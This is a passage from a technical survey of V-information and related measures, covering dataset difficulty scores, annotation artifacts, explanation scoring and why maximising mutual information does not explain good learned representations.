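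A useful difficulty score should change little when the model is retrained. On SNLI, PVIs from four BERT models trained with different random seeds had correlations of 0.88 to 0.90, and correlations between different models, such as BERT and GPT-2, were above 0.80. On CoLA, the correlations between different models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to CoLA having less usable information; scores for a dataset with none would be noise.

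Examples that human annotators disagree on also tend to have lower PVI, but the relationship is weak. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between PVI and the share of annotators who chose the most popular label, on both SNLI and MultiNLI.

Some of the examples with the lowest PVI are mislabeled. In CoLA, "Cynthia chewed" is labeled "ungrammatical" and has a PVI of −3.5 bits, although *chew* doesn't need an object. In SNLI, a premise describing a woman laughing is paired with the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing". The pair is labeled "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and has a PVI of −7.9 bits. But the lowest score in CoLA's test set belongs to "Wash you!", which is correctly labeled ungrammatical. Since a low PVI can indicate either a wrong label or a difficult example, someone has to read the example to tell which it is.

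### Finding artifacts by changing the input

An annotation artifact is a pattern, left by the way people created a dataset, that lets a model predict labels without doing the intended task. To find such patterns, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the input to keep only one attribute, then fine-tuned a new model on the result. The remaining V-information measured how useful the attribute was by itself.

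In SNLI, annotators read a premise and wrote hypotheses for it. These are BERT's average PVIs for each label, in bits:

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Words in random order | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Words common to both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

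BERT gets nearly half of the usable information from the hypothesis alone, even though the correct label depends on the premise too. The annotators must have worded entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses differently. Word order barely matters, which is surprising for a task meant to test sentence understanding.

The premise provides no usable information by itself, but it adds about 0.62 bits to the hypothesis (1.19 − 0.57, averaged over the labels). The inputs in the exclusive-or example are likewise informative only in combination. So the 0.57 bits from the hypothesis don't mean that BERT ignores the premise.

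The figure for each label is an average over a slice of the dataset, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against calling it V-information. Every example in the "entailment" slice has the same label, so a decoder trained on that slice alone would need no input and the V-information would be zero. The average of 1.19 bits measures how much the input helps a model that has to choose among all three labels.

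PVI also depends on the distribution that an example comes from. "That was great!" could be a restaurant review or a film review, and it may score differently in the two collections even with the same V. Similarly, one example's scores under different transformations are not comparable, because they come from models trained on different inputs. Shuffling the words raised the PVI of one SNLI pair, although it lowered the average, but this doesn't show that word order was misleading for that pair.

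### Hate speech and fifty words

Ethayarajh and colleagues also examined a dataset of tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". The full text contained 0.724 bits of information usable by BERT. When they removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words, mostly slurs and swear words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the original amount. A model could therefore do well on this dataset and still miss hateful posts that contain no slurs.

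The words might just signal negative sentiment. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues used conditional V-information, with sentiment as the baseline. The words still added 0.482 bits, so sentiment accounts for only 0.008 of the 0.490 bits. But the sentiment measure was crude. An automatic tool labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, and a finer measure might account for more.

To find other words that indicate the label, they removed one word at a time and measured how much the model's cross-entropy rose. They reused the model trained on complete texts because training a new one for each word would have taken too much computation. For SNLI contradictions, removing *Nobody* raised cross-entropy by 7.3 bits, *not* by 4.9 and *no* by 4.5.

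These numbers are harder to interpret than the earlier ones. Deleting *not* from "The woman is not laughing" changes the meaning, so a perfect model should stop predicting the old label. A large increase in cross-entropy therefore doesn't show whether the deleted word is an artifact or a legitimate reason for the label. The model also wasn't trained on sentences with words deleted. When Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted *is* from ungrammatical CoLA sentences, BERT's cross-entropy for the label "ungrammatical" rose by 2.7 bits, even though deleting a verb seldom repairs a sentence. Part of this increase may come from the mismatch with the training data. Fine-tuning on the altered text, as in the SNLI experiments, avoids this mismatch.

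### PVI from prompts

Fine-tuning two copies of a very large model takes a lot of compute. In 2023, Lu and colleagues introduced in-context PVI, which uses two prompts instead. One contains a few solved examples followed by the new input, and the other contains the same labels with empty inputs. The score is again the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct label under the two prompts. They tested the method on seven datasets, with models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

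The scores of individual examples depend more on the choice of solved examples than the average score does. Scores obtained with two different sets of solved examples had a median correlation of 0.71, and the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of cases. Model size also matters, since in-context PVI correlated negatively with annotator agreement for most models under 7 billion parameters. For GPT-3, the largest model, the correlation with annotator agreement was close to that of fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI (0.22 against 0.23) but lower on SNLI (0.17 against 0.37).

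The scores are also poor estimates of V-information in bits. On SNLI, GPT-3's correct predictions averaged 2.51 bits, but the maximum would have been about 1.585 if the empty prompt had given each label its true frequency. On CoLA, correct predictions averaged 1.16 bits and incorrect ones −7.68. At 72% accuracy, the overall average was about −1.3 bits, but V-information can't be negative. These discrepancies probably come from overconfident errors combined with an empty prompt that doesn't convey how common each label is. Lu and colleagues advise treating the scores as relative and prefer the original method for models small enough to fine-tune.

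They also tried using the hardest training examples as the solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.8% on MultiNLI and from 67.0% to 69.8% on SNLI, but each test used only 500 examples, so these gains could be due to chance. On CoLA, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 72.3%. One of the "hardest" CoLA examples was "John wrote books" with the label "unacceptable", so the model was probably learning from wrong labels in the prompt.

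### Unit tests for datasets

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests for datasets, similar to unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers write to see whether a piece of code does what it should. The user picks a feature Φ, such as the offensive words in a post, and calls the rest of the input Φ′. Each test checks whether some V-information is above or below a small threshold, which the paper sets at 0.01 bits.

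They applied the tests to SHP, a dataset of paired Reddit comments in which upvotes determine which comment is preferred. Φ was the difference in length between the two comments. They removed this difference by repeating the shorter comment until both had the same length.

| Quantity | Test passes if above threshold | Test passes if below | Length in SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_V(X → Y) | viability | unviability | 0.117 bits |
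| I_V(Φ → Y) | applicability | inapplicability | 0.066 |
| I_V(Φ′ → Y) | non-exclusivity | exclusivity | 0.031 |
| I_V(X → Y \| Φ) | insufficiency | sufficiency | 0.069 |
| I_V(X → Y \| Φ′) | necessity | redundancy | 0.073 |

Length alone provides more than half as much information as the full text. Developers train language models on such preferences, and the resulting models tend to write long answers. In a comparable dataset from Anthropic, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two model responses, length provided 0.037 bits.

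The chain rule provides a check on these estimates. The information Φ′ provides and the information the full text adds to it should sum to at least the information in the full text. They sum to 0.031 + 0.073 = 0.104 bits, but the estimate for the full text is 0.117. The combined error is therefore at least 0.013 bits, which is more than the threshold. The finding about length is far enough above the threshold to hold despite this error. But Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the rarity of a comment's words has no useful effect because it provided only 0.006 bits, and that result is too close to the threshold to be reliable.

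Their tests on older datasets agree with the earlier work. In SNLI, the words common to both sentences gave the T5 model 0.289 of 0.969 bits. For the hate-speech tweets, offensive words gave a small version of GPT-2 0.563 of 0.649 bits, an even larger share than BERT got from its 50 words. (Zhang and colleagues average log-probabilities over the tokens of a label, so their totals aren't directly comparable with BERT's when a label has several tokens.)

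### Should training data be easy or hard?

PVI can also help decide which examples to train on. Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs with negative PVI from a set of 43,000 preference pairs about harmlessness, then trained the language model Mistral-7B on the remaining 35,000. The model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 64.6% of test pairs, compared with 60.4% after training on all the data and 60.7% after removing the same number of pairs at random. On a second dataset, the filter removed almost half the pairs and accuracy hardly changed.

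After such filtering, averaging the remaining PVIs doesn't give the V-information of the smaller dataset, because the decoders were trained on the original distribution. Zhang and colleagues note that a precise figure requires training new decoders.

Other researchers have tried the opposite strategy, on the theory that hard examples teach a model more. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the hardest 1% to 75% of three question-answering datasets. They measured difficulty in five ways, including low PVI. Random selection was consistently competitive with all five, and often better.

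Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how well each selection covers the full dataset. They grouped the training examples into clusters and measured how far each selection's distribution over the clusters departed from the full dataset's. Random selections were always the closest, and methods that departed further tended to give lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Mislabelled examples may also have contributed, since they tend to have the lowest PVI. This would fit another of their experiments, in which they trained on five groups of examples with different PVI ranges. The lowest group was the least useful, and the middle to upper groups were the most useful.

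### Scoring explanations and reasoning steps

When a language model explains its answer, PVI can measure how much the explanation helps another model predict that answer. The difficulty is that an explanation can do this by simply repeating the answer. *REV* therefore uses a baseline b that restates the question and answer as a sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". The score of an explanation r is a pointwise form of conditional V-information:

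REV = log q₁(y | r, b) − log q₀(y | b).

On one set of common-sense questions, *REV* ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as crowdworkers did, while two accuracy-based measures did not. However, a high score doesn't mean the answer is right. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had similar average scores on such questions (0.92 and 0.99), although their accuracies were 77% and 59%. Both models could produce informative explanations for wrong answers.

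Another problem is that the baseline b contains the answer, so q₀ may already be almost certain of it, leaving little for a good explanation to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested this on yes/no questions from the StrategyQA dataset. They compared *REV* with a new score of their own and with ordinary conditional V-information, for which the baseline was only the question.

| Explanation | REV | Conditional on the question | RORA |
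|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

*REV* gave its highest score to the bare answer and its lowest to the useful facts. The conditional score favored leaks even more strongly, reaching 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693 for a yes/no question (in natural logarithms). Only RORA ranked the two explanations with facts highest, with nearly equal scores.

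RORA first trains a very simple model to guess the answer from the explanation, and marks the words that model relies on. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The final evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on whatever changed between them. RORA's scores rank explanations from four language models in the same order as human ratings do. However, the method treats anything a simple model can exploit as a leak, so it may also penalise an honest explanation that makes the answer obvious.

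*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to each step of a chain of reasoning. A step's information gain is its PVI about the final answer, conditional on the steps before it. Every step had a positive gain in 73% of human-written chains, compared with 35% to 39% of chains to which the researchers had added a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant sentence.

More than a quarter of the good chains thus contained a step that seemed useless. A step can become helpful only once a later one builds on it, just as one bit of an exclusive-or reveals nothing about the result without the other. When Prasad and colleagues added up the gains over every three consecutive steps, every total was positive in 92% of the human-written chains, but also in over 80% of the padded ones. The score measures progress towards whatever answer the chain reaches, so they test separately whether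 each step is correct. Even an informative, correct chain may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

### Online listings and AI shoppers

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used V-information to study whether sellers' product descriptions have started to influence AI agents more than they influence people. They collected over six million Etsy listings, had GPT-5-mini select or pass on each one, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict these decisions from the text. They trained separate models for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the average PVI for each period is an estimate of that period's V-information rather than an average over a slice of a larger dataset.

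The older listings contained 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two equally common outcomes. The newer ones contained 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the remaining 0.355 bits. Accounting for price, reviews and similar factors reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. V-information also rises when bad listings become easier to reject, so a more informative listing isn't necessarily more attractive. The words that made the agent's decision more predictable included both *scarce* and *junk*.

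Frey and Ethayarajh considered other explanations. If sellers were just using ChatGPT to polish their writing, rewriting old listings with an AI model should have a similar effect, but it added only 0.019 bits. Drug descriptions, which follow strict templates, showed no change over the same period. In a survey, the information usable by people changed by −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014).

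The data are observational, so they can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. But the timing suggests a link to ChatGPT. The increase began within half a year of its release, then faded, and returned after late 2024, when ChatGPT could browse current listings.

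## Why maximizing mutual information does not explain good representations

Mutual information has been used to train representations as well as to measure them. In 1988, Ralph Linsker proposed the InfoMax principle, which is to choose the representation R = φ(X) that maximises I(X;R), usually within constraints on φ. Without constraints, the principle is of little help because every injective φ reaches the maximum, including one that copies its input.

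In 2018 and 2019, several groups revived the idea to train networks without labels. They took two views of each input, such as two crops of a photograph or the past and future of a recording. One encoder turns the first view into R, another turns the second into S, and training maximises an estimate of I(R;S). Both are functions of the same input, so

I(R;S) ≤ I(X;R,S),

which makes the new objective a lower bound on the InfoMax objective.

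For example, *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) trained a network to pick out upcoming stretches of speech from a set of candidates. *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (Bachman, Hjelm and Buchwalter, 2019) used altered copies of the same image as the views. Researchers usually judged such networks by linear evaluation, the accuracy of a linear probe on the encoder's output. Bachman and colleagues reached 68.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, well above earlier methods.

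Even then, supporters of the approach saw that the quality of a representation did not depend only on the amount of information. In *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) found that maximising information about the complete image was often insufficient for classification, and that maximising the average information about its separate patches worked much better. They suggested that this second objective favours features that the patches share, because noise in one patch provides no information about the others.

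### InfoNCE and its ceiling

The most common estimate of I(R;S) is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced. Take a batch of K pairs (r₁, s₁), …, (r_K, s_K). A function f, called the critic, scores how well any r matches any s. Then

InfoNCE = average over i of ln [ e^f(rᵢ, sᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(rᵢ, sⱼ) ) ].

The mismatched candidates are called negative samples. InfoNCE equals ln K minus the cross-entropy of a classifier that must find the partner of rᵢ among K candidates. It therefore has the same form as the label-probe bound, with the position of the right partner as the label and ln K as the label's entropy. The original derivation relied on an approximation, but Poole and colleagues later proved that, for independently drawn pairs, the expected value of InfoNCE never exceeds I(R;S).

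InfoNCE also cannot exceed ln K, whatever the data, because the sum in the denominator includes the matching pair, which limits the fraction to at most K. With a batch of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. If any crop is enough to identify its source among ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, two crops of the same image share at least 14 nats. InfoNCE could reach that value only with all 1.28 million images in one batch.

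Other estimators avoid this particular ceiling, but McAllester and Stratos proved that no estimator can guarantee a large value from a realistic sample. Suppose a method turns N independent samples into a number that is a correct lower bound on mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then for any data and any N of at least 50, the number is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

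with probability at least 96%. For 60,000 samples the limit is 27 nats. A guaranteed bound of 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

The proof uses the fact that, for discrete variables, any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy of either variable. It compares two distributions that are hard to distinguish from a sample of size N. The first has an enormous number of rare values. The second keeps the most common values and replaces the rest with a much smaller set of equally likely ones. If this set has several times N² members, the sample will probably contain none of them twice. The two distributions then produce the same pattern of repeats, although the second has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A bound valid for both cannot exceed the smaller entropy.

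The limit applies only to distribution-free bounds, which assume nothing about the data, and it does not affect ordinary label probes because their labels have little entropy. For methods that maximise mutual information between images, nobody can verify by measurement alone that training has reached a high value. The true value may still rise, and a higher value may still be useful. Testing whether a higher value is useful requires an experiment that controls the true value.

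### Half-images of handwritten digits

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues ran such experiments on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They cut each image in half and used the top and bottom halves as the two views. After training the encoders without labels, they trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the top half's representation. Such a classifier gets about 85% right on raw pixels, and networks trained directly on the labels reach about 94%.

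One experiment used an encoder that is invertible by design. It consists of 30 coupling layers, each of which leaves some coordinates unchanged and shifts the others by an amount computed from the unchanged ones. Anyone with the output can recompute the shift and subtract it. I(R;S) therefore equals the information between the two half-images for every setting of the weights, so training cannot change it. Yet both the estimated information and the linear accuracy rose during training. The improvement must have come from the estimator's imperfections.

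They then trained the same kind of encoder to be bad. A linear classifier tried to predict the digit, while the encoder learned to make the classifier's output uniform over all ten digits. Accuracy started at the raw-pixel level, because the encoder began close to a plain copy, and then fell below it. A newly trained linear classifier did no better. These encoders keep all the information too, so a representation can maximise I(R;S) and still be worse than no processing at all. (Tschannen and colleagues point out that a lossless compression format such as PNG would make the same case, since a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed bits.)

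In a further experiment, the encoder could discard information. Both halves of an image received the same random noise, so preserving the noise would have increased I(R;S). The encoder again began as a near copy of its input, which preserves all the information. As the estimate of I(R;S) and the accuracy rose, the encoder became steadily harder to invert. It stretched some directions of the input far more than others, apparently suppressing much of the noise. Training was therefore moving away from an encoder that already maximised the true I(R;S), although an encoder can become harder to invert without losing information.

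If maximising information produced good features, a tighter bound should produce better ones. Tschannen and colleagues compared three critics for scoring pairs of vectors. The simplest was bilinear, with score rᵀWs for a learned matrix W. Another passed each vector through a small network before taking their inner product, and the most flexible fed both vectors into a single network. InfoNCE was close to its ceiling with all three, so the comparison depends on a second estimator without that ceiling. With that estimator, the most flexible critic gave the highest bound, but its features barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the best features.

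Finally, they trained two types of encoder until the estimated lower bound on mutual information reached a target of 2 or 4 nats. One was convolutional, applying the same small filters across the whole image, and the other was fully connected. They had similar numbers of parameters and did equally well when trained on labels. At equal bounds, the convolutional encoders gave clearly better features with both estimators. Equal lower bounds don't prove equal mutual information, so this result is weaker than the ones for invertible encoders, but it does show that the bound researchers were maximising is a poor guide to the quality of features.

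### What linear evaluation rewards

V-information resolves the puzzle. Linear evaluation tracks I_V(R → Y) for linear V, which an invertible map can raise or lower.

A single coupling layer can do both. Suppose a is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, Y is an independent fair bit, and the representation is the pair (a, Y). A linear decoder can recover Y exactly from the second coordinate. The coupling layer then adds 10 to the second coordinate whenever a is 1.

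| Value of a | Second coordinate before | Second coordinate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The best linear decoder now gets only 0.008 bits about Y. Applying the inverse layer brings this back to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit before and after, as it was for the good and bad invertible encoders.

The choice of critic may matter for a similar reason. A bilinear critic can match two halves of a digit only if the encoders represent the information they share in a form that a linear map can use. A more powerful critic can transform the features itself, so the loss can fall even if a linear map can't use that information. Tschannen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

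Van den Oord and colleagues had already found in 2018 that accuracy depends on the decoder. A linear classifier on their speech representation identified phones (individual speech sounds) with 64.6% accuracy. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained on the labels. Both classifiers used the same representation, so its mutual information with the phones was the same in both tests.

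### Distances, negatives and views

V-information explains what linear evaluation measures, but not why contrastive training tends to increase it. Tschannen and colleagues proposed an answer from metric learning, a field that trains networks to place similar items close together. InfoNCE can be rewritten as

ln K − average over i of ln [ 1 + Σ e^(f(rᵢ, sⱼ) − f(rᵢ, sᵢ)) ],

where the sum runs over all j other than i. Only differences between the scores of wrong and right partners matter. If both views share an encoder and the critic is an inner product, this is an existing metric-learning loss apart from a constant and the sign. Simple critics then make sense, because the goal is a space with meaningful distances rather than a tight bound.

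Metric learning also depends heavily on which negative samples the network sees. Van den Oord and colleagues got slightly better phone accuracy with negatives from the same speaker than from a mixture of speakers (65.5% against 64.6%). But InfoNCE is guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information only if the negatives are drawn independently from the whole population, and same-speaker negatives are not. Tschannen and colleagues simulated a violation of this condition with two variables that share only 0.02 nats. They held part of the variation fixed within each batch, which gave the variables a correlation of 0.9, and InfoNCE rose above the true mutual information.

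In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) analysed the contrastive loss directly rather than as a bound on mutual information. Many contrastive methods scale every vector to length 1, so they all lie on a sphere. As the number of negatives grows, the loss separates into two terms. One is lowest when both views of an input get the same vector (alignment), and the other when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere (uniformity).

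Uniformity resembles InfoMax because spreading the vectors out preserves information. Alignment requires more than high mutual information. If S were always the point on the sphere opposite R, each would determine the other exactly, but the two would be as far apart as possible.

Wang and Isola trained encoders on simple measures of alignment and uniformity, without the contrastive loss. The table gives accuracy for the best encoder of each kind.

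| Data | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (images) | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Film reviews | 77.5% | 73.8% |
| Product reviews | 83.9% | 81.0% |

The two properties explain the image results well but do not fully explain the text results. They also do not determine which inputs should be neighbours. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (Wu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a method treats every image as its own class and uses no altered copies of the images, exchanging the vectors of any two images leaves the loss unchanged. The vectors for cats could therefore be scattered among those for lorries without raising the loss.

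Cropping removes this freedom, because crops of different images can look alike and must then get similar vectors. Of the basic alterations in Wu and colleagues' experiments, cropping provided most of the benefit. Flipping an image or removing its colour, which does not make different images coincide, worked about as well as no alteration. Networks trained without alterations still learned something, so the architecture must also contribute.

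Contrary to the InfoMax advice, contrastive learning can work better when the views share less information. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) argue in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* that the best views share as little information as possible while keeping everything the later task needs. As they moved pairs of patches from high-resolution photographs further apart, the InfoNCE estimate fell steadily, while linear accuracy on two image datasets rose, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels and then declined. With stronger alterations of the images, they reached 73.0% on ImageNet. But the best views depend on the task. For example, views that differ in colour would be a bad choice for training a network to recognise colours.

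### The case for the information view

Despite these findings, mutual information can still be part of the explanation. Tian and colleagues state their principle in terms of it. Wu and colleagues showed that several methods with different origins all maximise lower bounds on the mutual information between views, which helped them simplify the methods. They could drop a large constant tuned to ImageNet from one popular implementation, and they found that its stored bank of old vectors was unnecessary. But they attribute good representations to the choice of views and negatives, so mutual information serves more as a common framework for the methods than as an explanation of why the representations are good.

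The most detailed defence is *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (Sabby, Sui and colleagues, 2025). It starts from another lower bound, the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(R;S) ≥ E[T(r, s)] − ln E[e^T(r, s′)].

Here T is a scoring function, s is r's true partner and s′ is a random one. The first term rewards high scores for true pairs and the second penalises high scores for random pairs. With the first term alone, an encoder could succeed by giving every input the same vector, which researchers call collapse.

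Some successful methods, including BYOL and SimSiam, have no negatives and no explicit second term. They use a small extra network, the predictor, and hold one encoder fixed while updating the other. Sabby and colleagues argue that the predictor replaces the missing term and that the alternating updates are a valid way to increase the bound. Their experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset support the first claim. A simple model built on the bound collapsed when they removed the second term, and adding predictors prevented the collapse. SimSiam collapsed without its predictor, but training it on the full bound instead brought its accuracy back to 88.4%, compared with 89.7% for the original.

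Their formal argument for alternating updates is weaker because it assumes that the first term is concave in the encoder's weights, which they acknowledge does not hold globally for deep networks. The bound they trained on is also limited to 2 nats, because its score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. This is less than the 2.3 nats needed to specify one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

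Higher estimates of mutual information did not mean better features, either. Among the methods with alternating updates, their simple model had the highest estimates under all three estimators they used. BYOL still did better in linear evaluation, with 91.3% against 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% against 70.7% on 100 classes of ImageNet, though a smaller batch handicapped the simple model on ImageNet. Sabby and colleagues conclude that maximizing mutual information is necessary to prevent collapse but "not by itself sufficient". The theory explains why collapse is bad, since a collapsed representation has no information about anything, but it does not explain why some encoders that avoid collapse are much better than others.

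### An objective built on V-information

If the decoder's limits matter, the training objective can include them. Dubois and colleagues did this in 2020 for supervised learning, where the labels are available. They started from the information bottleneck, which minimises

−I(R;Y) + β I(X;R).

The information bottleneck objective rewards a representation for information about the label and penalises it for other information about the input, with β setting the balance. Neither term depends on whether a given classifier can use the information. The decodable information bottleneck replaces both terms with V-information.

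The first term becomes −I_V(R → Y), and minimising it amounts to ordinary training with a classifier from V. The second term measures how well decoders in V can predict arbitrary labels within a class. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and someone randomly marks half of the cat pictures "0" and the rest "1". A decoder that can predict these marks from R can tell individual cats apart, which also allows it to memorise training examples. If no decoder in V can predict such marks within either class, a classifier that fits the training cats must give new cats the same label.

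Dubois and colleagues proved an ideal version of this claim. If the input determines the label, and R gives V as much information as possible about Y but none about arbitrary labels within a class, then every classifier in V that fits the training data as well as possible also reaches the lowest achievable test loss. In practice, they attach three or four extra classifiers trained to predict arbitrary labels, and train the encoder to make them fail.

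They tested this on CIFAR-10 by freezing each encoder and searching for a classifier that fits the training data but does badly on the test data. Lower losses are better.

| How they trained the encoder | Worst classifier found | Average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Bottleneck with approximate mutual information | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck, V too small | 1.54 | 1.47 |
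| Decodable bottleneck, V too large | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| Decodable bottleneck, matching V | 1.41 | 1.38 |

The best results came from penalising exactly the information that the later classifier could decode. Penalising what a larger V can decode should work equally well in theory, but that penalty is harder to estimate. A mismatch between V and the classifier causes a more basic problem in the term that rewards information about the label, because an encoder trained for powerful decoders can arrange the classes in a way that a weaker classifier cannot separate.

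The second term also helps predict how well a network generalises. Across 562 trained image networks, it had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the difference between training and test accuracy, compared with 0.39 for the best of four existing measures. The decodable bottleneck has a narrower advantage as a training method. The experiment in the table excluded other influences that help networks generalise, and under standard training conditions the bottleneck did slightly worse than dropout.

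## Measures that count the cost of learning to extract

V-information assumes that the observer has already found the best decoder in V. Two representations can therefore have the same V-information about a property even if a probe needs 100 labelled examples to read it from one and 100,000 from the other. A researcher with 1,000 examples could read the property only from the first.

The difference shows up in a learning curve, which plots a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data, L(n), against the number of training examples, n. If training finds the best decoder, V-information depends only on the value L(n) approaches as n grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, call this the loss–data curve and point out that the usual scores for a representation correspond to a point on it or an area under it.

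### An observer who is still learning

In 2021, Pimentel and Cotterell replaced the ideal observer with a Bayesian agent. The agent has a set of possible predictors and a prior, which gives the plausibility of each one before any data. After N labelled examples, it updates these plausibilities by Bayes' rule. Its belief, b_N, is the average of all the predictors' outputs, weighted by their updated plausibility. The Bayesian entropy is the expected cross-entropy of this belief:

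H_N(Y) = −E[log₂ b_N(Y)],

H_N(Y | R) = −E[log₂ b_N(Y | R)].

The Bayesian mutual information is the difference:

I_N(R → Y) = H_N(Y) − H_N(Y | R).

Bayesian mutual information takes its expectations over the true distribution. An older definition of entropy, the belief entropy, takes them over the agent's own belief, so an agent who is certain of something false has an entropy of zero. If an agent wrongly expects two independent fair coins to match two thirds of the time, seeing one coin gives it 0.08 bits about the other under the older definition. The Bayesian mutual information is −0.08 bits, because seeing the first coin makes the agent's predictions about the second worse.

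The *love* example, where the cue is a preceding determiner or possessive, shows how these quantities change with data. The agent keeps three tallies of nouns and verbs: one for all occurrences, one for occurrences with the cue, and one for occurrences without it. Each tally starts with one imaginary noun and one imaginary verb.

| Occurrences seen | H_N(Y) | H_N(Y \| R) | Bayesian information |
|---|---|---|---|
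| none | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| one noun, without the cue | 0.83 | 1.04 | −0.21 |
| 8, in the true proportions | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 40, in the true proportions | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| unlimited | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

After a single noun, the cue makes predictions worse. The overall tally now correctly favours nouns, but the agent with the cue favours them only where the cue is absent, and there nouns are no more common than verbs.

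With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the agent's predictors include the true distribution. Otherwise it converges to V-information, where V is the set of predictors that the prior allows. (Both results need some technical conditions.)

Processing can add Bayesian information even when the agent could do the same processing itself. Pimentel and Cotterell prove this with an example in which r is a count and the label is 1 with probability σ(r − m), where m is the average count. The agent knows this rule but doesn't know m. If it receives r, it has to average over its guesses about m, so its predictions are worse than the true probabilities. If it receives r − m, it can compute the true probabilities without any training data. Subtracting a constant is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. It also leaves the V-information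 of logistic decoders unchanged, because their constant term can absorb the shift. The agent gains because whoever subtracted m already knew it. A pretrained network may help a probe in a similar way, because it has already learned regularities that the probe would otherwise need labelled examples to find.

Pimentel and Cotterell measured this on part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. For each task, they ran 50 experiments, with training sets that grew from one example to the entire annotated corpus. In each experiment, they randomly chose a probe with up to two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units and trained it on every representation.

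For English dependency labels, BERT and related models gave negative information when examples were scarce, while fastText gave positive information. With more data, ALBERT, a lighter version of BERT, gave the most information in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT gave about as much information as fastText. Random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the data grew, as the theory predicts for two representations that both identify the word. Part-of-speech tagging was also hard for a probe with few examples, which weakens *Pareto Probing*'s case for harder tasks.

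The agents in these experiments were only approximately Bayesian. Averaging over all plausible neural networks is infeasible, so Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most plausible one, which amounts to training an ordinary probe with weight decay. A true average would probably give less confident predictions after a few examples, so some of the negative information may come from this approximation.

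### Online code length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the cost of learning by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels with a code that treats all C labels as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. Since a label with probability q costs −log₂ q bits, the online code length is

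t₁ log₂ C − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ(block i + 1 | its representations),

where qᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, up to 100%.

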